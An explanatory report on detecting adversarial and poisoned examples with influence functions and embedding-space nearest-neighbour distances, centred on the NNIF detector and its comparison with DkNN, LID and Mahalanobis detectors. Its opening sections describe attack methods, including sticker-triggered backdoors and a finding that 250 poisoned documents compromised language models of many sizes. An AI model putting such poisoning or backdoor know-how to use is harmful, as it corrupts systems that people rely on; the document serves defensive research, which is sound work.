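# Detecting adversarial and poisoned examples with influence functions and nearest-neighbour distances

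## What do influence functions and nearest-neighbour distances measure?

Influence functions and nearest-neighbour distances both relate a machine-learning model's behaviour on an input to the examples in its training set. An influence function estimates how much each training example affected the model's error on that input. A nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the input is from the closest training examples, using the lists of numbers that the model's layers compute for each. Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, where they were used to find single observations that greatly change a result. Nearest-neighbour methods are among the oldest ways to classify data. Security researchers adopted both because tampering with inputs or training data may disturb the usual relation between them.

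### An attack at test time and an attack at training time

Most of this work concerns neural network classifiers, which take an image or a text and return a label. A network computes its output using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how far the output is from the correct label. An attacker can interfere before or after training.

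An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters slightly at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it. The standard illustration, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after a faint change to its pixels, though a person still sees a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced the image by working out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then moving it 0.007 in that direction. That step is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, but its effects add up across pixels. In a linear model whose n weights have average size m, a well-chosen change of ε in every input value shifts the output by εmn, so changes too small to see can have a large effect if the image has enough pixels. The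 problem persists in newer systems. According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), medium-sized classifiers hardened on ImageNet photographs alone kept only limited robustness after alignment with text.

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker plants or alters to change what the model learns. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, poisoned the training data of a classifier for US street signs with mislabelled images of stop signs that had a small sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. The trained network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images, but it classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned examples and shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

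In clean-label poisoning, the altered examples keep labels that look correct, so a person who checks the data for wrong labels might not notice them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that one poisoned image can control how a classifier labels a chosen test image if the victim adapts an existing network to a new task. If the victim trains the whole network, the attack takes about 50 poisoned images. The volume of data used to train large models offers little protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

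*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) classifies backdoors as attacks on both training and testing, because the attacker must later add the trigger to an input. Adversarial examples don't alter the training data, so defenders trying to detect them inspect incoming inputs and usually assume the training set is clean, while defenders searching for poison suspect that the training set has been tampered with.

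### Embeddings, neighbours and the AUC

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, and the results are its activations. The embedding of an input is the vector of activations at one layer, here usually the penultimate one. The last layer then produces a score for each label. Because it can only separate classes with flat boundaries, training tends to gather the examples of one class in one region of the embedding space.

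An input's nearest neighbours are the training examples whose embeddings are closest to its own in straight-line distance. Sorting the training examples by this distance gives each one a neighbour rank, and the first k are the k nearest neighbours. For example, if three training examples lie at distances 0.4, 0.9 and 2.5, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying every distance by ten would leave the ranks unchanged, which is a reason to record both ranks and distances. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives the input the most common label among its k nearest neighbours. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) cites several earlier studies in which this label agrees closely with the network's own output, and therefore treats distance in the embedding space as a measure of how much a training example bears on a decision.

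Distance in the embedding space can differ from the similarity a person perceives. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that adversarial examples undermine the practice of using network features to approximate perceived similarity, because two images that a person cannot tell apart can fall in the regions of two different classes. An embedding distance measures how far apart inputs are in the network's representation, including any mistakes in that representation.

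Any detector that uses such distances returns a score, and the usual measure of its quality is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random normal one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Suppose two attacked inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two normal inputs score 0.5 and 0.1. The attacked input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one attacked and one normal input, so the AUC is 75%. The AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare. But where attacks are rare, a detector with a high AUC may still raise far more false alarms than true ones.

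### The influence score, step by step

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions into deep learning to estimate how a model's predictions would change if one training example were missing. Retraining without the example gives the true change, called the leave-one-out effect, but measuring it for every example in a training set of 50,000 would take 50,000 retrainings. Influence functions avoid retraining by replacing the removal with a tiny change in the example's weight, whose effect can be calculated using calculus.

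Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples. Training finds the parameters θ₀ that minimise R. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that the parameters must minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

instead. Call the new minimiser θ(ε). At ε = 0 it is θ₀. Setting ε = −1/n removes z altogether, since z entered the average with weight 1/n.

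The next step is to differentiate this optimum. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to the parameters, is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ₀. Hence

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The chain rule does the rest. The loss on a test input t depends on ε only through the parameters, so its rate of change is the test gradient times dθ/dε:

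I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The influence score I(z, t) of a training example z on a test example t is minus the test gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the training gradient. The predicted change in the test loss from removing z from the n training examples is −I(z, t)/n.

A negative score means that extra weight on z would lower the test loss, so z is a helpful example, while harmful examples have positive scores. The rest of this report follows this sign convention, which is Koh and Liang's. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. For instance, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines the score for removing an example, so helpful examples have positive scores.

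Computing the loss on a test input also requires a label, and a deployed detector doesn't have the correct one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the label that the model predicts. Helpful examples are then those that support the model's prediction, whether or not it is correct.

### A data set of three points

The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter. One example is the line y = θx, fitted by least squares to the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4), with the loss ½(y − θx)². The best slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 10/6, or about 1.667. The line passes above the two identical points and below the third.

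The first point's gradient is −x(y − θx) = −(1 − 1.667) = 0.667. The Hessian here is a single number, the average of x², which is 2. So dθ/dε = −0.667/2 = −0.333, which means extra weight on the first point would flatten the line. Dropping the point corresponds to ε = −1/3, which gives an estimated change in θ of +0.111. Refitting to the remaining two points gives a slope of 9/5 = 1.8, so the true change is +0.133.

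The estimate has the right sign but is one sixth smaller than the true change. It divides 0.667 by 6, the sum of x² over all three points, whereas removing the point reduces that sum to 5. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that influence functions also tend to underestimate the effect of removals on real data, especially in models with many parameters relative to the number of examples.

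For a test input (3, 6), the model predicts 5, the test loss is 0.5, and the test gradient is −3. The influence scores are +1 for each of the two identical points and −2 for the third. The third point is helpful because it pulls the line up towards the test input, and the other two are harmful. The formula predicts that removing the first point lowers the test loss by 0.333, and refitting without it lowers the loss by 0.320. The three scores sum to zero because the training gradients cancel at an exact minimum. An example is therefore helpful or harmful only relative to the rest of the training set.

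Self-influence is the influence score of a training example on its own loss, I(z, z). It is never positive when the Hessian is positive definite (the loss curves upwards in every direction), because giving an example extra weight cannot increase its own loss. Examples are therefore compared by the magnitude of their self-influence. The first point has a self-influence of −0.222 and the third −0.889, which is four times as large in magnitude. A large magnitude means that the model fits the example poorly, or fits it only because it was in the training set. Koh and Liang used self-influence to choose which emails in a spam collection a person should recheck for wrong labels.

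### Substitutes for the inverse Hessian

The Hessian of a network with p parameters has p² entries. A network with ten million parameters is small by present standards, but its Hessian has 100 trillion entries, which take up about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. The computation needed to invert the matrix grows with p³, and the inverse may not exist. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the loss surfaces of neural networks are often flat or curved downwards in some directions, and that developers rarely train to a true minimum. The common fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. Many implementations also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature. Influence estimates for deep networks can be badly wrong even with these fixes.

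What the score requires is only the product of the inverse Hessian with the test gradient. Given that one vector, each training example costs a single dot product with its own gradient. There are several ways to approximate the vector or to shrink the problem:

- Iterative solvers, such as conjugate gradients and LiSSA, refine a rough answer through repeated products of the Hessian with a vector, each about as expensive as a gradient, and never write the matrix down.
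- EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the matrix with a combination of two much smaller ones, one for the layer's incoming activations and one for the gradients at its output, whose eigenvalues it then corrects.
- TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, multiplies every gradient by a random matrix that projects it to far fewer dimensions, where inversion is cheap and the inner products between gradients survive approximately.

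Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, explain that LiSSA approaches the exact answer but can take thousands of steps, whereas EK-FAC is fast but has a bias that more computation does not reduce. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up the iterations and needs only hundreds of them. Researchers have mostly chosen speed so far. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) still uses it with damping. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that TRAK may fail to separate truly influential examples from unrelated ones if its projection has too few dimensions. All of these methods still have to store or recompute a gradient for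 every training example, which *LoRIF* (2026) treats as a separate bottleneck.

Other variants are simpler or more radical. GradSim, one of the methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compare, drops the Hessian and scores examples by the similarity of their gradients. TrackStar replaces the Hessian with a matrix of correlations between compressed gradients. Keenan and colleagues randomly perturb the trained parameters and record whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together. To a first approximation, this yields the same quantity as a damped influence function.

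### What the model learned from, and where the input lies

Influence functions and nearest-neighbour distances overlap in what they measure. Suppose a developer trains only the last layer of a two-class network, which amounts to logistic regression on the embeddings. In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, the size of the influence score depends on how badly the model fits the training example, how badly it fits the test input, and the inner product of their embeddings, weighted by the inverse Hessian. The sign of the score depends on whether the labels match and on the sign of that inner product. An inner product is large when the embeddings point the same way, so a near neighbour with the same label tends to be a helpful example.

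The other factors can make influence disagree with distance. A neighbour that the model already fits perfectly has a gradient near zero and hardly any influence, however close it lies. The inverse Hessian magnifies directions in which the training data vary little, because few other examples constrain the model there. When Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of the score for a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the test image's label came out as helpful, although the full score marked many of them as harmful. In a network that told dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were pictures of dogs. These experiments compared influence with raw-pixel similarity, a weaker measure than embedding distance, so they probably overstate the gap that a detector can exploit.

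Distance in a network's embedding space can reveal changes to an image that people can't see. Koh and Liang used influence to design invisible changes to one training image out of 1,800, and with a separate attack for each target they flipped the dog-and-fish network's answer on 335 of 591 test images. In pixels, the altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in the embedding space they moved by about the average distance in that space.

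Influence concerns what the model learned from, while embedding distance concerns where the input lies, so an attacker may be able to fake one without the other. Keenan and colleagues note that some attacks evade detectors that rely on position alone by using inputs that produce activations resembling normal ones. They argue that influence provides separate evidence because it depends on whether two inputs rely on the same parameters.

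Cohen and colleagues expected the two measures to pick out much the same training examples for a normal input but different ones for an adversarial input. They based a detector, NNIF (Nearest Neighbor Influence Functions), on this expectation, which they illustrate with one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The 25 nearest neighbours and the 25 most helpful training examples lay close together around the original image in the embedding space, but were far apart for its adversarial version.

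## How does the combined detector flag an adversarial input?

NNIF detects the expected mismatch by measuring how far the input's most influential training examples lie from it in the embedding space. A simple classifier, trained on normal images and attacked copies of them, decides whether these distances are large enough to flag the input as adversarial.

### From influence scores to an alarm

Cohen and colleagues start from a finished network, which they leave unchanged, and assume that its training data are clean. For each of three image collections they used 49,000 images for training, 1,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The validation images, which the network did not train on, serve to build the detector:

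1. Discard the validation images that the network misclassifies, and make an attacked copy of each one that remains.
2. For every image, normal or attacked, compute the influence score of each training example.
3. Keep the M most helpful and the M most harmful training examples.
4. Sort the whole training set by distance from the image's embedding, and look up the neighbour rank and the L2 (straight-line) distance of each of these 2M examples.
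5. Train a logistic regression on the results to separate normal images from attacked ones.

Each image therefore yields four groups of M numbers: the ranks of the helpful examples, their distances, the ranks of the harmful examples, and their distances. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a new input, the detector repeats steps 2 to 4 and applies the learned weights. A defender can also include ranks and distances from other layers of the network. Each extra layer adds 4M numbers, but the lists of helpful and harmful examples stay the same.

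Cohen and colleagues chose M separately for each combination of attack and dataset, using cross-validation over values from 10 to 500. On CIFAR-10 they chose 50 for the one-step attack that produced the panda image, and 500 for the elastic-net attack, a slower method that favours changing few pixels. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, M never exceeded 50. Each of those classes has only about 490 training images, so a long list would soon include images that aren't closely related.

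With a large M, the logistic regression can easily fit noise because it has more weights than training examples. At M = 500, a single layer supplies 2,000 numbers per image, but the CIFAR-10 network classified only 937 of the 1,000 validation images correctly, which leaves at most 1,874 normal and attacked images to learn from. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect also can't choose M to suit it.

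### A toy case

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a network has 1,000 training images and M = 3. The network classifies a photograph of a cat correctly, and then classifies an attacked copy of it as a dog. The detector finds the following values:

| Version of the photograph | Helpful ranks | Helpful distances | Harmful ranks | Harmful distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2, 5, 11 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 640, 710, 880 | 7.1, 7.4, 8.3 |
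| Attacked | 95, 160, 240 | 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 | 590, 730, 860 | 5.9, 6.6, 7.3 |

The images that most support the answer "cat" are among the normal photograph's closest neighbours, but at least 94 other images are closer to the attacked copy than those that most support "dog". The harmful examples are far away in both cases, so their ranks are of little use to the detector.

For simplicity, suppose the logistic regression uses only the average helpful distance, with a weight of 2 and a constant of −5. The normal photograph has an average distance of 1.0, so s = −3 and the estimated probability of an attack is about 5%. The attacked copy has an average distance of 4.0, so s = 3 and the estimated probability is about 95%.

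### Why the two signals should agree

The reason is easiest to see in the last layer. Let h be an input's embedding and W the last layer's weights, so that Wh gives one score per class and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p. Write y for the label as a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to W is

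(p − y)hᵀ

The first factor is the prediction error, e = p − y, and the second is the embedding. Multiplying the gradients of a test input t and a training example z entry by entry, and adding the products, gives

(eₜ · e_z)(hₜ · h_z)

which is the similarity of their errors times the similarity of their embeddings. If the inverse Hessian is left out, the influence score is minus this product. As in the two-class case, the most helpful examples combine a large error with a similar embedding, but with several classes the two errors must also point the same way.

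Leaving out the inverse Hessian is a large simplification in general, but a small one for NNIF as implemented in its released code. The code uses an iterative solver that starts from the raw test gradient. It takes 49 steps for a validation image and five for a test image, with each step using a batch of 200 training images, whereas Koh and Liang took 5,000 steps, each using a single image. After five steps, the result is still close to a multiple of the raw gradient, except in directions where the loss curves most sharply.

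Here is the product at work, again with invented numbers, for a network with three classes:

| Image | Probabilities of cat, dog, ship | Label used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test photograph, normal | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | cat | −0.10, 0.08, 0.02 |
| Test photograph, attacked | 0.45, 0.53, 0.02 | dog | 0.45, −0.47, 0.02 |
| Training cat A | 0.99, 0.008, 0.002 | cat | −0.01, 0.008, 0.002 |
| Training cat B | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | cat | −0.50, 0.45, 0.05 |
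| Training dog C | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | dog | 0.40, −0.45, 0.05 |

The normal photograph's error has a positive inner product with the errors of both training cats and a negative one with that of the training dog. In many image networks, all activations in the embedding are zero or positive. The embeddings then cannot reverse these signs, so the cats are helpful and the dog is harmful. The photograph's nearest neighbours should also be cats, because training gathers each class in one region. The two signals agree because both select images of the predicted class.

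Influence scores and nearest-neighbour distances agree less well on how to rank individual cats. Suppose cat A's embedding has an inner product of 0.95 with the photograph's, and cat B, which is further away, has 0.70. The product of the errors is 0.0017 for A and 0.087 for B, so A's score is −0.0016 and B's is −0.061. B is 38 times as helpful as A because the network fits B badly.

Training examples with high loss therefore dominate the helpful list. Embedding similarity may vary by a factor of two within a class, while errors can vary by a factor of hundreds. When Koh and Liang left the training error out of their formula for logistic regression, many images whose true influence was close to zero appeared highly influential. The CIFAR-10 network that Cohen and colleagues attacked had a training accuracy of 99.75%, so it misclassified only about 120 of its 49,000 training images. Much of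 any helpful list probably comes from a small pool of images that the network got wrong or nearly got wrong. For NNIF to work, these images only have to be closer to normal inputs than to attacked ones, and they need not be the input's nearest neighbours.

The size of the test input's own error multiplies every score by the same amount, so only the error's direction affects the order within the lists.

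### What an attack changes

An attack moves the embedding gradually, but the predicted label changes all at once. In the example, the attacked photograph has only just crossed from cat to dog. Suppose its embedding has an inner product of 0.8 with the embeddings of both cat B and dog C. Cat B, which was the most helpful image, is now harmful, with a score of +0.35, and dog C is helpful, with −0.31. The helpful list has switched from cats to dogs, but the embedding has only reached the edge of the dogs' region. Its neighbours may therefore still include many cats, and the dogs that support the new label are further away than helpful examples usually are.

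Tonni and Dras (2023) found some direct evidence of this pattern when they adapted NNIF to text in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*. They plotted a film review and its attacked version, each with its 25 nearest neighbours and 25 most helpful training examples. Many of the attacked review's neighbours lay near the original review, while its most helpful examples lay near the attacked review itself. The plot showed only one review, projected onto two dimensions, and they described the separation as less clear than in the idealised picture. For images, Cohen and colleagues noticed that the most harmful examples always came from a different class than the normal image, as expected from the product of errors and embeddings.

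The same reasoning suggests that an attack could avoid a mismatch in the last layer by pushing the embedding deep into the dogs' region, close to the dogs that support the answer. Earlier layers might still reveal a mismatch, because influence scores in NNIF cover the parameters of the whole network. In any linear layer, the gradient is also a product of the layer's input activations and the gradient at its output, which *LoRIF* uses to compress gradients. The attacked photograph still produces activations much like a cat's in the first layers, so these layers may assign high influence to different training images from the last layer.

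The other weakness is false alarms. A normal photograph near the border between two classes can have the same combination of distant supporting training examples and mixed neighbours as an adversarial input, especially if the network misclassifies it. Cohen and colleagues removed misclassified images from the validation and test sets, including about 8% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 32% of those in CIFAR-100, but a deployed detector would have to judge such images too.

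### Which label the formula uses

A deployed detector has to compute influence with the predicted label, which may be "dog" for an attacked photograph of a cat. An experiment that used the true label, "cat", would give the detector information it can't have in deployment. The helpful training examples would then be cats while the photograph's embedding would lie near the dogs, so the mismatch would follow almost automatically.

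The paper's pseudocode passes each image to the influence function with a label y but does not specify where the label of an attacked image comes from. The text refers to training examples associated with the network's prediction for the image, "either normal or adversarial". Before computing influence, the code that Cohen and colleagues released replaces the label of each image, normal or attacked, with the network's prediction for that image. The reported results therefore don't depend on knowing the true label of an attacked image. For normal images, the replacement makes no difference because the network classifies all the remaining ones correctly.

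### A reversed sign in the supplement

The paper gives the influence score with a minus sign, as Koh and Liang do, so the most helpful examples should have the lowest scores. The supplement's pseudocode computes the same formula but takes the examples with the highest scores as the helpful ones. Following the pseudocode literally would therefore swap the lists of helpful and harmful examples.

The experiments do not appear to contain this error. The released code also treats the examples with the highest scores as helpful, but it gets the scores from the Darkon library. Neosapience's *Source code for darkon.influence.influence* (2017) multiplies the gradients and the inverse Hessian without the minus sign, then divides by the number of training examples. The resulting score is the predicted rise in the test loss if the example were removed, so the most helpful examples have the highest scores.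 According to the library's documentation, a negative value means a bad effect on the test loss.

The slip matters only to someone who reimplements the method from the pseudocode, and perhaps not even to them. Swapping the lists only reorders the four groups of numbers, and a logistic regression trained on all four would learn the same rule with its weights reordered to match. But Cohen and colleagues also propose a simpler detector that flags an input when its distances to the most helpful examples pass a threshold. With the lists swapped, that detector would use the distances to the most harmful examples, which separate normal from attacked images much less well.

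### What one answer costs

NNIF looks for the training examples with the most extreme scores, so it has to score every training example. For each input, this requires an inverse-Hessian product and the gradient of every training example, which is as many gradients as one full pass of ordinary training. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks for 200 passes, so checking 200 inputs would take as many gradients as training the classifier did.

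Building the detector takes even more computation. Scoring a thousand validation images and their attacked copies requires up to 98 million training gradients, about ten times as many as training the classifier. Each further attack in the study requires half that number, because the scores for the normal images can be reused.

To make the experiments feasible, Cohen and colleagues scored only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images, chosen at random, for each test set. The released scripts are set to 5,000. For the validation images they scored the full training set, so they trained the logistic regression on complete lists but applied it to test inputs with partial ones. If M is 50, the 50 most helpful images in the sample correspond roughly to the top 245 in the full set. They called the sampling a coarse approximation but found it sufficient for high detection scores.

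Scoring training examples also took a lot of computation with text, so Tonni and Dras scored only a random 6,000 of them and used only 5,000 normal and 5,000 attacked texts to build and test the detector. Their detector generally improved as M grew, so they set M to 500, although much smaller values sometimes worked best for images.

### Would cheaper influence estimates help?

Cohen and colleagues wrote that NNIF must become significantly faster before anyone can deploy it. They suggested a lookup table that maps an input's nearest neighbours to the most influential training examples. Each training example would have a list of probabilities describing its influence on each class, and the detector would average these over the input's neighbours. They did not test the idea. It would be fast, but it would derive influence from the input's position in the embedding space, whereas NNIF relies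 on comparing influence with position. The resulting detector would resemble a check of whether the neighbours support the predicted class, which does not require influence functions.

*FastIF* (2020) speeds up the search for influential examples by computing influence only for the input's k nearest neighbours. This works if the most influential examples are usually close to the input. Tonni and Dras rejected it because NNIF detects attacks by finding inputs whose most influential examples are far away, and *FastIF* would leave those examples out of the search.

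Newer methods search more widely, but they reduce different parts of the computation. Wang and colleagues' ASTRA method improves only the inverse-Hessian product. They point out that finding the most influential examples still requires a backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) over the entire training set, so the amount of computation grows with the number of training images.

Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, remove the backward pass at test time. For each training example, they run some further training steps with slightly more weight on that example, and again with slightly less, and store the resulting changes in the parameters. The difference between the two altered networks' outputs on a new input then estimates the example's influence. But this takes two runs of the network per training example, so NNIF would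 need 98,000 runs for each input with the full CIFAR-10 training set. Storing one change for each of 49,000 images would also take about 22 gigabytes, even for the network Ma and Nyarko tested, which has only 110,000 parameters.

Storing compressed gradients is more promising for NNIF. *LoRIF* computes the gradient of every training example once, stores it in compressed form, and compares each new input's gradient with the stored ones. In one test it scored 1,000 inputs against 233,000 training examples in 7 seconds, while an earlier method, LoGRA, took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. The loading time was spread over all 1,000 inputs, so a detector that handles inputs one at a time would gain less unless it kept the gradients in memory. That should be possible for a training set the size of CIFAR-10. *Traceprop* (2026) instead addresses how the stored gradients are prepared,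 by compressing them during the backward pass that computes them.

These methods could remove most of the obstacle that Cohen and colleagues faced in 2020. A detector would still compute one gradient for each input and compare it with the whole training set, but would no longer recompute 49,000 gradients every time. However, the compression must preserve the order of the most helpful examples well enough for their distances to remain informative, and speed tests on language models do not show that it does so for attacked images.

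The last-layer formula allows a detector that needs even less memory and computation. A training image's gradient in that layer is its error times its embedding, so a defender can store these two factors instead of the gradient without losing information. With ten classes and an embedding of 512 numbers, this takes 522 numbers per image instead of 5,120, or about 100 megabytes for 49,000 images. Without the inverse Hessian, scoring an input would then take about as much computation as a nearest-neighbour search. But the detector would use only embeddings, labels and the network's output probabilities, so it would lose any information that the earlier layers' gradients add.

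## Does it detect more than detectors that use embeddings alone?

Cohen and colleagues compared NNIF with three embedding-space detectors, which judge an input by where its activations lie relative to those of training data and don't use influence scores. NNIF had the highest AUC in 14 of 18 tests and tied for the highest in another. It is harder to tell whether influence scores caused this advantage, because NNIF also gives its logistic regression many more numbers per image than the other detectors do.

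### Three detectors without influence scores

Papernot and McDaniel introduced Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) in 2018 as a way to judge how far to trust a prediction. DkNN checks whether an input's neighbours have the label that the network predicts. At each layer, it finds the k nearest training examples and counts those with a different label. The total over all layers is the nonconformity of input x with label j:

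α(x, j) = Σ over layers of (number of neighbours of x whose label is not j)

To judge whether a count is unusually high, DkNN compares it with the counts for a calibration set of normal images held out of training. The result is an empirical p-value:

p(x, j) = share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j)

Suppose k = 10 and the network has three layers, so each input has 30 neighbours. The network labels an input "dog", but 18 of its neighbours are not dogs. If only 3 of 300 calibration images have 18 or more neighbours from other classes, the p-value for "dog" is 0.01, so the training data hardly support the label.

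Papernot and McDaniel did not build an attack detector from these values. Cohen and colleagues built one by training a logistic regression on them, but used only the penultimate layer because results with all layers were very poor. For CIFAR-10 they chose a k of 4,800 to 5,000, about the number of training images in a class. With so many neighbours, DkNN compares the input with the whole region of a class and hardly depends on the few closest images.

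Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If training examples fill an m-dimensional space evenly, the number within distance r is proportional to rᵐ, so doubling the distance multiplies the number by 2ᵐ. The growth rate therefore reveals the dimension. Ma and colleagues, who proposed the detector in 2018, estimate it from the distances r₁ to rₖ of the k nearest neighbours:

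LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ)]

Four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 3.9. If the distances are 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, the LID is 22.6, because the number of neighbours rises from none to four over a short range of distances. Ma and colleagues expected attacks to push inputs off the low-dimensional surface on which normal data lie, into regions with a higher LID. Their detector is a logistic regression trained on LID scores, one from each layer. The training data include normal images with random noise, labelled as normal, so that the detector does not simply learn to flag noise.

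LID has two limitations in this comparison. It depends only on ratios of distances, so it can't show whether all the neighbours are unusually far away. The detector also takes neighbours from batches of 100 images instead of the whole training set. For CIFAR-100, a random batch contains about one image per class, so most of an input's ten neighbours must come from other classes.

The third detector, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations of each class at each layer. Write h for the input's activations, μ_c for the mean of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which all classes share. The detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

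M(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the data vary in each direction. Suppose a class has its mean at the origin, with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a straight-line distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16, so the second point is much more unusual for the class. The detector also shifts each input slightly towards the closest class before scoring it, which tends to separate normal inputs from others more clearly. As with LID, a logistic regression combines one score per layer.

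The inverse covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis detector has a similar effect to the inverse Hessian in an influence score, since both magnify directions in which the training data vary little. The detector therefore already has some of what influence functions add to plain distance, but it treats each class as a single cloud of points and ignores individual training examples.

### Results when the defender knows the attack

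Cohen and colleagues attacked ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The attacks had access to the classifier's parameters but took no account of any detector. There were six:

- FGSM is the one-step attack behind the panda image.
- PGD takes many smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit.
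- JSMA changes only a few pixels, but by large amounts.
- DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest class boundary and stops just after crossing it.
- CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change in straight-line distance that produces the wrong label.
- EAD, the elastic-net attack, conducts a similar search but favours changes to few pixels.

They trained each detector on the same attack that they then tested it on. The AUCs below, in per cent, are for detectors that used all layers, except for DkNN:

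| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN | 87.8 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 86.8 | 85.2 |
| | LID | 98.2 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 83.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 94.7 | 89.4 |
| | NNIF | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | DkNN | 93.7 | 83.5 | 76.7 | 93.8 | 73.8 | 78.4 |
| | LID | 92.3 | 78.6 | 51.6 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 51.1 |
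| | Mahalanobis | 99.9 | 96.4 | 62.1 | 74.4 | 78.5 | 62.9 |
| | NNIF | 100.0 | 97.5 | 77.2 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 74.9 |
| SVHN | DkNN | 85.2 | 94.6 | 91.1 | 95.2 | 79.1 | 84.8 |
| | LID | 99.9 | 97.1 | 93.9 | 95.8 | 80.1 | 87.9 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 94.5 | 95.8 |
| | NNIF | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 96.2 | 97.4 |

NNIF scores highest on DeepFool, CW and PGD for all three datasets. It outscores the Mahalanobis detector by an average of 0.8 percentage points on SVHN, 2.4 on CIFAR-10 and 11.4 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, DkNN comes closer to NNIF than the Mahalanobis detector does. It nearly equals NNIF on DeepFool and outscores it on EAD, although no detector reaches 80% on either attack. NNIF's clearest advantage is on CIFAR-100 under PGD, where it scores 96.6% and the next best detector scores 78.5%.

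Much of this advantage depends on the earlier layers. When all four detectors use only the penultimate layer, NNIF leads in 11 of the 18 tests. The Mahalanobis detector then beats NNIF on JSMA for every dataset, and on FGSM for CIFAR-10 (96.8% against 87.8%) and SVHN (98.1% against 91.1%). On FGSM for CIFAR-100, DkNN scores 93.7%, ahead of NNIF at 87.2% and the Mahalanobis detector at 83.9%.

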